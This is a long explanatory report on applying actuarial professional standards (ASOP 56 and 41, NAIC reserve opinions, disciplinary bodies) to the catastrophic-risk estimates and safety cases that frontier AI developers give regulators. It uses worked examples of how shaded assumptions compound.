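# Professional standards for the risk estimates AI developers submit to regulators

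## Risk estimates, safety cases and the actuarial profession

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now put in writing how likely they think those systems are to cause a catastrophe. They publish some of these judgements, and recent laws require them to send some to governments. They usually express the likelihood in words rather than numbers. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rated the catastrophic risk from AI that automates research and development as "very low" in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026).

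No industry-wide rule sets what range of probabilities that phrase covers, how much evidence a developer needs before using it, or who is accountable if it turns out to be badly wrong. The evaluation group METR read the same part of the report, along with some unpublished material, and concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. Both organisations may have been careful, but they had no agreed test for settling the disagreement.

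Insurers and pension funds have faced a version of this problem for much longer. They depend on actuaries, who estimate financial risks such as deaths, claims and pension costs. American actuaries work under written rules for making and reporting these estimates. Before comparing those rules with AI practice, it helps to define four terms that people in AI safety often confuse.

### Estimates, thresholds and safety cases

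A risk estimate is a statement, in numbers or words, of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from an international safety guideline, which combines the probability of harm to people with its severity. A developer might, for example, estimate a one in a thousand chance that criminals will use its model to black out a large city within the next year. "Very low risk of catastrophe" is also a risk estimate, but a much vaguer one, because the reader has to guess the probability and often the period.

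A risk threshold is a level of risk above which a developer or regulator says that nobody may train, use or release a system without further safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a system poses unacceptable risk if its chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more per year. The paper offers this figure as part of a sketch and does not claim that a case built on it would be sound. The example shows that a usable threshold has to specify a probability, a period and a severity. It also applies to only one system. If a hundred systems each sat right at that limit, the combined chance of such an event could be as high as one in a hundred thousand per year, and each developer could still truthfully report that its own system did not exceed the limit.

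Developers more often use a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and is used in place of a direct measure of risk. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this level as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Reaching it obliges OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards. The definition does not include a probability. Testers can try the model on hard targets, which is much easier than estimating how often someone will succeed in misusing it.

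A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies had traditionally assured safety by following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push companies to think through the safety of the whole system. Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as having objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which they all apply. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince the reviewer otherwise.

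In a small example adapted from their sketch, a developer wants to offer a model to anyone with a free account. It argues that the model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, even if someone tries to make it cause one. Outside experts have specified which abilities would be worrying, and tests show that the model lacks them. The developer leaves a margin for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model. Once improvements use up that margin, the safety case lapses and the developer has to write a new one.

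Critics say safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence either way, although most practitioners think safety cases work. The method is new to AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

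### How the pieces fit together

With the illustrative threshold above, the developer's claim comes down to one inequality:

$$P(\text{1,000 or more deaths in a year} \mid \text{the system, deployed as described}) < 10^{-7}$$

The left side of the inequality is the risk estimate, and the right side is the risk threshold. The condition after the bar is the scope of the safety case. The safety case's arguments and evidence are the reasons to believe the inequality holds.

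If the estimate is given as "very low", one reader might take it to mean one in a hundred and another one in ten million. These readings differ by a factor of 100,000, and only the second is anywhere near the threshold. Changes in a rating are hard to interpret for the same reason. When Anthropic moved its rating for alignment risk (roughly, the danger from models that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, the two phrases by themselves showed the direction of the change but not its size.

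Capability thresholds do not fully avoid the need to estimate risk, although they let a developer show that a model lacks some ability without writing down a probability. Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must justify the developer's framework as well as show that the developer followed it, which means explaining why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release. That explanation is a claim about how likely harm is, so the choice of threshold already implies a probability. Once a model crosses the threshold, as Astra did, the argument has to rest on the safeguards, and somebody must judge how often they will fail.

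So whichever route a developer takes, it relies on a risk estimate, whether or not it states one. The methods for producing these estimates remain unsettled. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on how to manage risk from frontier AI, and note that most AI-specific risk standards date from a time when each AI system was built for a limited kind of task.

### Who makes and enforces the rules for actuaries

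Actuaries were once in a somewhat similar position. Li, an actuary who sits on one of the committees that now draft the profession's rules, writes in *The Life of an ASOP* that before the 1970s actuaries relied mainly on professional judgement and informal guidance from their organisations. Pressure for firmer standards came as actuaries moved into new kinds of work and as regulators and the public began to examine their work more closely. The United States now has four kinds of body that deal with individual actuaries.

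Five American professional associations admit actuaries as members and hold them to a Code of Professional Conduct. Some, such as the Society of Actuaries, also run the examinations. The American Academy of Actuaries publishes qualification standards, which set out the education and experience an actuary needs before signing a formal opinion and require continuing education every year. The requirements depend on the subject, so an actuary with decades in property insurance cannot simply start signing pension work. AI has no comparable standards. The person who estimates biological weapons risk might be a biologist, a machine learning engineer or a policy specialist, and no outside body assesses whether they are competent to do so.

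The Actuarial Standards Board, founded in 1988, sets the profession's standards. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it has sole authority over the Actuarial Standards of Practice (ASOPs). A volunteer task force drafts a standard, the board publishes the draft for comment, and after revisions the board votes on it. The board approved a draft of its introductory standard in December 2011, received thirteen comment letters, and adopted the final text 15 months later, in March 2013. The standard took effect that June. By comparison, Anthropic expects to publish a new risk report every three to six months.

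That introductory text, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 1* (2013), explains how the rules bind actuaries. Each of the five organisations requires its members, through the Code, to satisfy whichever ASOPs apply to their work. "Must" marks a step to which the board sees no reasonable alternative, and "should" marks normal practice. An actuary can depart from either without breaching the standard by disclosing the departure as the standards require. This suits a field with many unusual cases because it lets experts use their judgement and creates a record when they depart from normal practice, but it depends heavily on somebody reading the disclosures.

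The nine-member Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and holds hearings where it sees fit. It can counsel an actuary privately or recommend discipline, which the actuary's own organisation then decides whether to impose. According to the board's *Annual Summary 2025* (2026), it has completed 716 cases since 1992, excluding requests for advice. It recommended a reprimand or public discipline in 61 of them, about one in twelve, and dismissed more than three quarters, some with guidance. These totals are consistent with either a well-behaved profession or a lenient one.

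The same board has also answered 2,056 requests for guidance, nearly three times the number of complaint cases. Some requests in 2025 came from actuaries whose managers were pressing them to sign defective filings or had changed assumptions the actuaries had developed with care. An actuary in that position can call a board member in confidence and ask what the Code requires, but a researcher at an AI company whose manager softens an assumption in a risk report has no equivalent professional body to consult.

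The state insurance regulator receives much of the finished work. The states are the main regulators of insurance in the United States, and insurers file documents with them such as proposed prices and signed opinions on reserves, the money an insurer sets aside for claims it expects to pay. The regulator is the only one of the four outside the profession. The standards and disciplinary bodies have close ties to the professional associations, and the Academy's president chairs the committee that appoints the disciplinary board. Li acknowledges that one motive for writing standards is to make it unnecessary for legislatures to write them, provided regulators can trust the profession to follow appropriate practice. Where the law conflicts with an ASOP, the law governs.

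### Rules for estimating and limits on risk

Almost everything in the ASOPs concerns how an actuary arrives at a number and what must be disclosed about it. They mostly don't prescribe the number itself. The Actuarial Standards Board says its standards generally do not mandate "a particular outcome", and accepts that two actuaries can follow the same standard, both use reasonable methods, and get different results. Rules of this kind are process standards. A risk limit, like the one-in-ten-million figure above, caps the risk itself. Insurance has limits as well, but they tend to come from the law. For example, the European Union's Solvency II rules require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred.

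An AI developer could document its risk model, disclose every assumption, have a qualified outsider check the work, and conclude that its system has a 5% chance per year of killing a million people. The developer would have fully met a process standard. Whoever sets the limit on acceptable risk would still have to decide whether anyone may run the system, because good actuarial practice can't settle that.

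If a risk limit has no process standard behind it, a small change in expert judgement can decide whether a system passes. Suppose the limit is one in ten million a year, and a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong in sequence. If the developer's experts give each a one-in-fifty chance, given the ones before, the combined risk is one in 6.25 million and the system fails. If they say one in sixty instead, the risk is about one in 13 million and the system passes. Nobody can tell a one-in-fifty judgement from a one-in-sixty judgement by inspecting it, and a company waiting to release a product has a strong incentive to prefer the second. A process standard cannot establish which figure is right, but it can require the developer to disclose who chose the figure, on what evidence, and how much the result would change if the figure were wrong. The American standards on modelling and actuarial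 communications require roughly the same of actuaries.

Which actuarial rules could govern the probability claims that developers put into safety cases and compare with risk thresholds, and where does the comparison with insurance fail? Four actuarial cases are relevant: the American standards for documenting a model and taking responsibility for its assumptions, the signed opinion on an insurer's reserves, the near-collapse of the British insurer Equitable Life and the rules that followed it, and Florida's certification of hurricane loss models. The three AI cases are the filing duties in new AI laws, Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review of them, and attempts to quantify catastrophic AI risk.

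## How American actuaries must document a model and own its assumptions

Two standards from the Actuarial Standards Board apply to almost any risk an American actuary might estimate. *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, in force since October 2020, covers how an actuary builds, chooses or uses a model. *Actuarial Communications* (2010), known as ASOP 41, covers what the actuary must tell the people relying on the result and who is named as responsible for it.

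ASOP 56 defines a model broadly, as a simplified representation of relationships in the world, with inputs, a step that processes them, and results somebody can use. Both the concepts and the output can be non-quantitative, so a structured argument that ends in a rating such as "low" could well count as a model if an actuary produced it. The standard applies when the actuary judges that relying on the output has a material effect on whoever does so. There is no "bright line" here, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *Modeling—for Pension Actuaries* (2023), a non-binding guide. Adding up a table of results probably isn't modelling, but measuring what a pension plan owes is, even if the law fixes some of the inputs.

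### Purpose and assumptions

Suppose an insurer wants to start covering electric cargo bikes and asks an actuary to estimate the cost. The actuary should first understand what the model is for. A model that is good enough for setting an average price may be useless for working out how much money the insurer needs to survive a terrible year, which depends partly on whether one warehouse fire could destroy 500 bikes. The actuary should also confirm that the model can do the job. That includes considering how detailed it is, which dependencies it accounts for, and whether it can show how much the results might vary.

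ASOP 56 defines an assumption as an explicit input that comes from data, from professional judgement, or from the law or another party. An actuary who takes responsibility for setting an assumption should consider using the insurer's actual experience, adjusted to fit the circumstances. This insurer has none, so the actuary would look for other relevant experience, such as other companies' claims on ordinary electric bikes, and adjust it for the higher price of a cargo bike. The standard also lists expectations about the future, for example from market prices, and "other relevant sources of data or information".

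That last item is a catch-all. Nothing in the list requires the actuary to stop because the data are too thin, so someone estimating a harm that has never happened could meet this part of the standard mostly by using judgement. They would still have to believe the assumption is appropriate for the model's purpose and disclose the model's material weaknesses.

Assumptions also have to be consistent with one another. If the actuary assumes that the price of new bikes will rise 10% a year while the price of spare parts stays flat, they should disclose the inconsistency and any reason they know for it. When they rerun the model a year later, they should check, where practical, whether the inputs they didn't change are still appropriate.

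### When every assumption leans the same way

Say the actuary's best guess is that a bike has a 10% chance per year of an accident or theft, that owners claim for half of these, and that the average claim costs $2,000. The expected cost per bike, in dollars, is

$$0.10 \times 0.50 \times 2000 = 100$$

Now suppose the insurer is keen to launch, and the actuary shades each factor down by 20%. The chance of an incident becomes 8%, the share of owners who claim becomes 40%, and the average claim becomes $1,600:

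$$0.08 \times 0.40 \times 1600 = 51.2$$

The estimate has fallen to about 51% of its original value. Each change looks defensible alone, because nobody knows whether the true accident rate for a new kind of bike is 8% or 10%. But if the insurer charges $75 per bike, it would lose $25 on each one by the first calculation and make almost $24 by the second, before expenses.

Using the optimistic end of the range for every factor is much harder to defend than using it for one. If each of three factors independently had a one in five chance of being as low as its optimistic figure, the chance of all three being that low would be one in 125. The chance of the total being that low is somewhat higher, because it could also happen in other ways, such as one factor being tiny and the others normal. The effect grows with the number of factors, since lowering each of *n* factors by 20% leaves 0.8<sup>n</sup>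 of the estimate, which is 26% with six factors and 11% with ten. Overestimates compound too, so three factors that are each 20% too high make the estimate 73% too high.

The Actuarial Standards Board says that an actuary deciding whether a model's assumptions are "reasonable in the aggregate" should look at whether the model's output is reasonable, because optimism or conservatism in several assumptions can produce an unreasonable result even if each one seems fine. This is a good rule, but the actuary needs something to compare the output with. A bike insurer can look at what its competitors charge and, after a year, at its own claims. Without a comparable figure, whether the output is reasonable is just one more judgement by the person who chose the inputs.

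The rule also doesn't stop an actuary from issuing an unreasonable number. The actuary should, however, disclose unreasonable output that results from combining the assumptions, if it is material. That makes some sense when a client or a legislature chose the assumptions and the actuary's job is to warn everyone what follows from them.

### Other people's models, experts and tests

Actuaries often use models they didn't build. For example, insurers rent hurricane models from specialist firms, and the actuary who uses one may have a limited view of how it works. In that case, the actuary should disclose how far they relied on the model and make a reasonable attempt to understand the basics: what its developers designed it for, how it generally works, what it is most sensitive to, and where it is strong or weak.

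An actuary can also rely on experts in other fields, much as an AI developer might ask five virologists how much its model would help an attacker. In deciding how much to rely on them, the actuary may consider whether they are experts in the relevant field, whether other experts have reviewed the model and materially disagree about it, and whether it meets any industry or regulatory standard. The actuary may also consider whether the underlying science is likely to produce useful models for the purpose, which is a good question to ask about forecasts of unprecedented events. All of these considerations are optional, and the actuary is required only to disclose the extent of the reliance.

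ASOP 56 is firmer about testing. The actuary should test the model enough to make sure it reasonably represents what they intended. They might check the formulas, trace the inputs back to their sources, or change one assumption and see whether the output changes as it should. If doubling the accident rate triples the expected cost of insuring a cargo bike, the model probably has a mistake.

The actuary should also validate the model's output by checking it against reality. Suggested methods include running the model on past conditions and comparing its output with what happened, testing a predictive model on data not used to build it, and comparing the results with those of a different model. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the first two methods can't test the final number, though they might test some of the steps leading to it.

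If the model feeds into an actuarial report, the actuary should disclose:

- the model's intended purpose
- material inconsistencies among the assumptions, and the known reasons for them
- unreasonable output from combining assumptions, if material
- material limitations and known weaknesses
- the extent of reliance on other people's models
- the extent of reliance on experts

An actuary should understand the model's major sensitivities, but ASOP 56 doesn't specifically require the actuary to tell the reader how much the answer would change if a key assumption were wrong. I think this is the standard's biggest gap for anyone who wants to use it for AI, where so much depends on a few uncertain inputs. The standard also doesn't require the actuary to disclose confidential information.

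### Whose number it is

ASOP 41 applies once the actuary has a result to communicate. The communication should identify the actuary responsible for it. It can also name the employer, but this doesn't change the actuary's responsibilities. James Gutterman, writing as a member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, explains that actuaries have to give their own names and credentials and shouldn't attribute their work solely to an employer. A risk report issued only in a company's name would not meet this rule.

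Readers can also take any material assumption or method to be the named actuary's own unless the actuary identifies someone else as responsible for it. An actuary who uses a client's number without disclosing its source therefore can't later blame the client for it.

When a client chooses an assumption, the actuary has nothing to disclose if the choice doesn't conflict significantly with what the actuary would consider reasonable. If it does, the actuary must disclose the conflict. If the actuary can't tell, because checking would take a lot of extra work or because they aren't qualified to judge, they should disclose that instead. In either disclosure, the actuary should name the assumption and say who set it and why.

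In a deliberately extreme example from Gutterman, the board of an underfunded city pension plan directs its actuary to use the Northampton Table, an eighteenth-century mortality table. People died much younger then, so the plan appears to owe half as much. An actuary who accepts the job should state prominently, not in a footnote, that the table is unreasonable. Gutterman also suggests requiring anyone who shares the report to share all of it, so that local journalists can see why the liabilities fell.

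In the example, the board might enact an ordinance requiring the table. ASOP 41 would then treat the table differently, as an assumption set by law. The actuary should disclose the law, the assumption, and that the report follows the law, but doesn't have to say whether the assumption is reasonable unless another standard requires it. In a comment reproduced in STUMP's blog post *Public Pensions* (2017), the actuary Carol Marler asks whether this gives public pension plans a special way out. Based on the wording of ASOP 41 alone, it seems to give them one.

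An actuary who isn't independent, financially or otherwise, can still do the work but should disclose any pertinent information about their lack of independence that isn't already apparent, including whether they are acting as an advocate.

If the same actuary later reaches a materially different result on the same issue, they should make clear that the earlier result is no longer valid and explain why it changed. If the bike actuary had moved from $100 to $51.20 between two reports, they would have had to explain all three reductions. The wording covers only "the same actuary", so a company could avoid the explanation by replacing its actuary between reports.

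The actuary's report should set out the methods, procedures, assumptions and data clearly enough that another actuary qualified in the same area could make an "objective appraisal" of whether the work was reasonable. The other actuary doesn't have to agree with the result but needs enough information to dispute a particular step, which an unexplained rating doesn't provide.

### How much is left to judgement

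The duties above vary a lot in strength, depending on whether the wording is "must", "should" or "should consider". "Must" is rare in the standards, as the American Academy of Actuaries points out, and ASOP 56 never uses it. Its firmest duties use "should", so an actuary can depart from them by explaining the nature, rationale and effect of the departure. "Should consider" is much weaker. According to the Actuarial Standards Board, an actuary who considers a step and decides it isn't appropriate has complied and doesn't need to disclose anything.

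| Step in ASOP 56 | Wording | If the actuary decides against it |
|---|---|---|
| Validate the model's output | "should" | Explain the departure, if material |
| Disclose reliance on experts | "should" | Explain the departure, if material |
| Prepare documentation | "should consider" | Nothing to disclose |
| Obtain a review by another professional | "may consider" | Nothing to disclose |

So an actuary can comply with the standards even if they build a complicated model, keep little documentation beyond what the report must contain, and show the model to no other professional.

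The argument for leaving this much to judgement is that actuarial work varies enormously. Coggins, who chaired the standards board in 2016, wrote that actuaries routinely face new problems and unique situations, so the standards have to leave them wide discretion. For example, an earlier draft of ASOP 56 had guidance on margins, the extra amounts an actuary adds for safety. The board deleted it because some purposes require a margin and a margin is inappropriate for others. An insurer setting aside money for claims may want to err on the high side, but someone valuing the same business for a sale wants the most accurate figure.

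The argument against relying on an actuary's judgement is that the actuary is often under pressure from the person paying for it. In the comment on STUMP, Marler cites an Academy survey in which the most common ethical concern was pressure from clients or managers to select inappropriate assumptions. Writing for the Society of Actuaries (2016), Gold asked why actuaries weren't warning the public about badly underfunded state and local pension plans, and wrote that the boards of these plans generally don't want actuaries "yelling 'fire'". Gold did not accuse individual actuaries of neglecting their duty. The Society of Actuaries' *Expert Public Pension Panel Recommends Improved Financial Management* reports that a panel the society assembled also wanted changes to how pension actuaries set assumptions, and encouraged the standards board to consider writing those changes into its standards.

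The rules are also somewhat circular. The Actuarial Standards Board explains "reasonable" steps as those taken with the care that, in the actuary's professional judgement, the assignment needs. It adds that actuaries should comply in good faith and not strain the meaning of the text, but it is hard to prove that someone failed to take the care they thought necessary.

The case for discretion is strong for methods and margins but weaker for outside review. Variety in the work is more a reason to let reviewers use their judgement too than a reason to do without them. Review costs money and would be excessive for a small job, but the standard could have made it normal practice for estimates with large consequences. Other settings have further checks, such as the signed opinions that American insurance regulators require and Britain's mandatory rules on review.

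### How long a standard takes

The Actuarial Standards Board traces ASOP 56 to the late 1990s, when it began work on the earthquake and hurricane models that insurers were using to set prices. That work led in 2000 to ASOP 38, a narrow standard for property and casualty actuaries using models from outside their expertise. In 2010 the board asked its life insurance committee to start on a modelling standard. A discussion draft released in February 2012 drew nineteen letters. The board then decided that the standard should cover every area of practice, and it set up a new task force.

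The task force released its first exposure draft for public comment in June 2013 and received 48 comment letters. The second followed in November 2014 (37 letters), the third in June 2016 (28) and the fourth in December 2018 (26). The board adopted the standard, ASOP 56, in December 2019, six and a half years after the first draft, and gave actuaries until October 2020 to prepare. The board had also approved a broader version of ASOP 38 in 2014 but held it until ASOP 56 was ready. That version became the Actuarial Standards Board's *Catastrophe Modeling (for All Practice Areas)* (2021).

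Some of this slowness is deliberate. Fitzgerald, Coggins and Riley (2018), in *Actuarial Happy 30th Birthday, ASB!*, recount that in 1983 the Academy's president described the profession's lack of standards as "actuarial anarchy". They add that its leaders believed new standards would only gain acceptance with broad support among actuaries. One of the board's designers worried about undue influence from actuaries and their employers, but also about a board so independent that its standards conflicted with legitimate practice. Anyone can comment on a draft, though the board ignores anonymous letters and publishes signed ones. Li notes that actuaries can count writing a comment letter towards their required annual training.

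Consultation can also soften a rule. The board received 37 letters on its second draft of the 2010 version of ASOP 41, and 19 of them objected that the draft seemed to require actuaries to write a full report in nearly all circumstances. The board replied that it hadn't meant this, and expanded the guidance on when an actuary can leave things out.

The Actuarial Standards Board has been revising ASOP 41 again since at least June 2022, when it released a first draft that drew 38 letters. The second draft, *Actuarial Communications*, went out in late 2024. It would require an actuary who disclaims responsibility for a client's assumption because it conflicts with their own judgement to also explain how it conflicts, why they still used it, and how far readers can rely on the results. The draft would also stop a government from treating an assumption it chose for its own employees' pension plan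 as one set by law, which would address Marler's worry and the Northampton ordinance. But it dropped the guidance on keeping documentation that ASOP 56 refers to.

The Actuarial Standards Board published a third draft of its proposed revision of ASOP No. 41 on 2 March 2026, with comments due by 1 June (American Academy of Actuaries, *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision*, 2026). The board's *Comments on proposed ASOP No. 41 revision* (2026) lists 21 letters. Kent (2026), writing for the Academy's casualty council, called a provision that lets actuaries omit some disclosures from a report "a slippery slope", because regulators, auditors and examiners may need the information even if the actuary didn't write the report for them. Because "reasonableness is in the eye of the beholder", Kent also wanted guidance on the test of whether another actuary could appraise the work.

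Kent's council wanted only some of the rules to be stricter. It suggested deleting the sentence about governments' own pension plans, which it considered too vague for such a general standard. It also said that explaining changed results would be too burdensome if actuaries had to do it for each new round of a recurring assignment, such as an annual opinion. But readers of recurring reports have the greatest need to know why a number changed.

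The American Academy of Actuaries' pension committees raised a different problem in *Comments on Third Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 41* (2026). Several actuaries may sign one report. For example, a healthcare actuary might take responsibility for the medical cost assumptions in a valuation of retirees' benefits, and a retirement actuary for everything else. The committees wanted the standard's wording to allow for this split. They also worried that an actuary at a large global firm might have to disclose a conflict in another department without knowing it existed.

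The Actuarial Standards Board does not appear to have adopted the revision yet. Its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still included the revision in June 2026, and its latest announcements on 20 September did not mention adoption. A new standard normally takes effect about four months after adoption, so actuaries are almost certainly still working under the 2010 text. Kent asked for a longer gap this time because the actuaries whom insurers appoint to sign opinions on their reserves often start preparing their supporting documents more than four months before the deadline.

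## The signed opinion on an insurer's reserves

ASOP 41 requires actuaries to put their names on their reports, but it doesn't require anyone to check the reports afterwards. State insurance law requires much more for one kind of estimate, an insurer's reserves. Almost every American property and casualty insurer (one that covers things like cars, buildings and legal liability) has to attach a Statement of Actuarial Opinion to its annual financial statement, in which a named actuary judges whether the reserves are reasonable.

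Reserves are hard to estimate because claims can take years to settle. Someone hurt in a car crash in December 2025 may still be suing in 2030, and the insurer may not have heard about the crash when it closes its 2025 books. The insurer's managers choose how much to set aside. Every dollar they leave out makes the company look a dollar richer before tax, so the managers of a struggling insurer have a reason to estimate low.

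The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the state regulators, writes the rules for the opinion. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Loss Reserve Law Manual* (2025) reprints the NAIC's 2025 instructions and notes that most states have a law or regulation requiring insurers to follow them.

### Who may sign

The insurer's board of directors, or a committee that reports to it, must appoint the actuary by 31 December of the year the opinion covers. The insurer then has five business days to tell its home state's regulator the actuary's name and confirm that the actuary is qualified.

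To qualify, an actuary needs the education and experience that the Academy sets for this opinion, normally including three years of relevant work under someone already qualified to sign. They also need an accepted credential, such as fellowship of the Casualty Actuarial Society, and must usually have passed an exam on American insurance regulation and financial reporting. They must also belong to a professional body that enforces the Code of Professional Conduct and takes part in the disciplinary system. This last condition gives discipline some legal force, because an actuary expelled from every such body could no longer qualify. A regulator can approve someone who doesn't meet these conditions, but the insurer must then attach the approval letter to its filing every year.

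The actuary has to give the board a written account of their relevant experience, and the board has to record that it reviewed the account. The actuary can be an employee of the insurer or an outside consultant, as long as the opinion discloses which.

Insurers with less than $1 million in premiums and less than $1 million in reserves can file a sworn statement of those amounts instead of the signed opinion. Others can apply for a hardship exemption if the opinion would cost more than 1% of their capital and surplus or 3% of their premiums, whichever is less.

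### From a range to an opinion

The opinion has four labelled sections. The first identifies the actuary and their relationship to the insurer. The second lists the reserves in dollars and names the company officer who supplied the data. The third gives the actuary's opinion on whether the reserves comply with state law, follow accepted actuarial standards and make a "reasonable provision" for unpaid claims. If the actuary used someone else's work for a material part of the reserves, this section must also name that person, even if they aren't an actuary. In the fourth, the actuary comments on risks and anything unusual.

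Suppose the actuary thinks any figure from $90 million to $110 million is a reasonable estimate of an insurer's unpaid claims. The type of opinion then depends on the carried reserve, which is the figure in the insurer's accounts.

| Situation | Type of opinion | What the actuary should also disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer carries $92 million | Reasonable | Nothing about the range |
| The insurer carries $88 million | Inadequate | The minimum reasonable figure, $90 million |
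| The insurer carries $115 million | Excessive | The maximum reasonable figure, $110 million |
| The actuary can't estimate the cost of old asbestos claims, which may be material | Qualified | The item, the reason, and the amount if the insurer discloses it |
| The data are too poor to support any conclusion | No opinion | The reasons |

If the actuary's range starts at $90 million, an insurer carrying $92 million gets the same opinion as one carrying $100 million. An insurer carrying $88 million can avoid an "inadequate" opinion by adding $2 million to its reserves. It could also try to persuade the actuary to start the range at $88 million, which costs the insurer nothing and is much harder for an outsider to detect.

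The range covers the estimates that the actuary considers reasonable today, not the best and worst outcomes, so the claims could still end up costing $125 million.

The last two rows of the table are alternatives to a confident answer. When one item is unknowable, the actuary can issue a qualified opinion, which still states whether the rest of the reserves are reasonable.

The actuary also has to choose a materiality standard, a dollar amount they consider significant for this insurer, and explain the choice. They then state whether significant risks could push the cost of claims above the reserves by that much.

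Suppose the insurer carrying $92 million in reserves has a surplus (assets minus liabilities) of $50 million. The actuary might choose 20% of the surplus, or $10 million, as the materiality standard. Claims of $103 million, well within the actuary's own range, would exceed the reserves by $11 million. It would then be hard to deny that the insurer faces a significant risk of a material shortfall, even though its reserves are reasonable. With a standard of $25 million, the actuary could deny that risk more easily. The NAIC doesn't prescribe a figure, but the opinion lists both the standard and the surplus, so readers can judge whether the standard is suspiciously high.

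The actuary should also describe the insurer's own major risks, such as a run of lawsuits against trucking firms it covers. The instructions tell actuaries to leave out broad statements about the economy, the courts or politics, which would apply to every insurer.

### What the regulator sees

The public can generally read the opinion but not the actuary's range. By 15 March, the regulator should receive a summary, presumed confidential, that gives the actuary's range or best estimate (or both), the carried reserve, and the difference between them. The regulator can therefore see that $92 million is near the bottom of the range, while a policyholder learns from the opinion only that it is reasonable.

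The full analysis is in a separate actuarial report, which is also confidential. It has to show how the actuary got from the basic data to the conclusions, how the actuary's estimates have changed since the previous report, and the reasons for any material change. The insurer keeps the report for seven years and must have it ready by 1 May, or within two weeks of a regulator's request. If the report is missing or unacceptable, Minnesota law lets the regulator hire another actuary at the insurer's expense.

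The regulator's staff have a checklist for reading the opinion. One step in a draft of the NAIC's *Statement of Actuarial Opinion Worksheet* (2026) is to confirm that the amounts in the opinion match those in the insurer's financial statement.

Actuaries have interpreted parts of the standard form differently, so the NAIC's working group on actuarial opinions proposed clarifying several disclosures for 2026 in its *Blanks Agenda Item Submission Form* (2025). It also proposed deleting a disclosure that was inconsistent and of limited use to regulators. An earlier working draft, the NAIC's *Actuarial Opinion*, would require more detail when an actuary relies on someone else's analysis for a material part of the reserves. The actuary would have to report what share of the reserves the analysis covers, whether they reviewed it, and what they concluded.

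### Replacing the actuary

Two actuaries can reach different ranges that are both reasonable, as Walling notes in *Corporate Governance and External Peer Review* (2025). The insurer carrying $88 million could therefore dismiss its actuary and look for one whose range is $85 million to $105 million. The new actuary could honestly call the reserves reasonable.

The NAIC's rules make this harder to hide from the regulator. When the board replaces the actuary who signed the last opinion, the insurer has five business days to notify the regulator. It then has ten more to send a letter describing any disagreements with the former actuary over the past 24 months about the content of the opinion, including its type, its wording, the data and the risk of a material shortfall. The letter must include disagreements that were resolved to the actuary's satisfaction, so the regulator should still hear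 about it if the insurer argued for $88 million and then gave in.

The insurer also has to ask the former actuary whether they agree with the letter. The former actuary has ten business days to reply in writing, and the insurer must pass the reply on to the regulator. A new actuary who doesn't review the former actuary's work has to disclose that.

This addresses much of the gap in ASOP 41 that lets a company avoid explaining a changed result by replacing its actuary. It does less about an actuary who gives in to the company before there is a recognizable disagreement.

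If the actuary finds that factually incorrect data led to an erroneous opinion, they have five business days to tell the board in writing, and the insurer must forward the corrected opinion to the regulator. Under the instructions, an opinion isn't erroneous just because claims turned out higher than the actuary projected. If the actuary can't tell whether the opinion needs to change and the insurer doesn't supply the necessary corrections and support within ten business days, the actuary should notify the regulator directly. The instructions protect actuaries from liability for statements they make in good faith under this rule.

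### What the signer risks

An actuary who signs an opinion takes responsibility for work that other people did. Gutterman, a member of the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline, gives the example of an actuary who certifies a health insurer's prices for 500 small employers using a list from a colleague. Besides disclosing that the list came from a colleague, the actuary should question outliers and might check a few entries against the original files, but doesn't have to audit the whole list.

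The board can recommend discipline but not impose it. It opens a case after receiving a complaint or adverse information about an actuary, and its chair and vice chairs can dismiss the case without taking it to the full board.

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline handles few complaints. Its *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026) records 19 new complaint cases in 2025 and nine closed. The board dismissed six of the nine (five of them with guidance), counselled one actuary and recommended discipline in two cases. Its *Annual Summary of Activities 2024* (2025) records six new cases and seven closed, one of which ended in a recommendation of public discipline. Of the 24 cases open at some point in 2025, eleven concerned pensions and only five concerned property and casualty work.

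The Code also requires actuaries to report other actuaries' apparent material violations if they can't resolve them. Of the 114 requests for guidance in 2025, 31 concerned this duty, including one from an actuary whose managers were pressing them to ignore possible violations. None of the complaint cases that year alleged a failure to report. That may be because actuaries nearly always report what they see, but failures to report are also hard to detect.

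Few actuaries are penalized, but the penalties can be serious. In August 2026, the American Academy of Actuaries (2026) suspended a member for a year over a valuation of retirees' medical and life insurance benefits. It had publicly reprimanded another in June 2025 (American Academy of Actuaries, 2025). The IPPFA, an association of Illinois public pension funds, describes a two-year suspension that probably ended an actuary's pension work in the state, because Illinois law required certain pension work to be done by a member of the Academy or the Society of Actuaries, and he didn't belong to the Society. He had kept working for some of the funds while the complaints against him were pending.

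An actuary can also face a lawsuit. Minnesota's law allows the insurer to sue its appointed actuary but generally shields the actuary from damages claims by outsiders, which would include policyholders whose insurer runs out of money.

### Alaska's suit against Mercer

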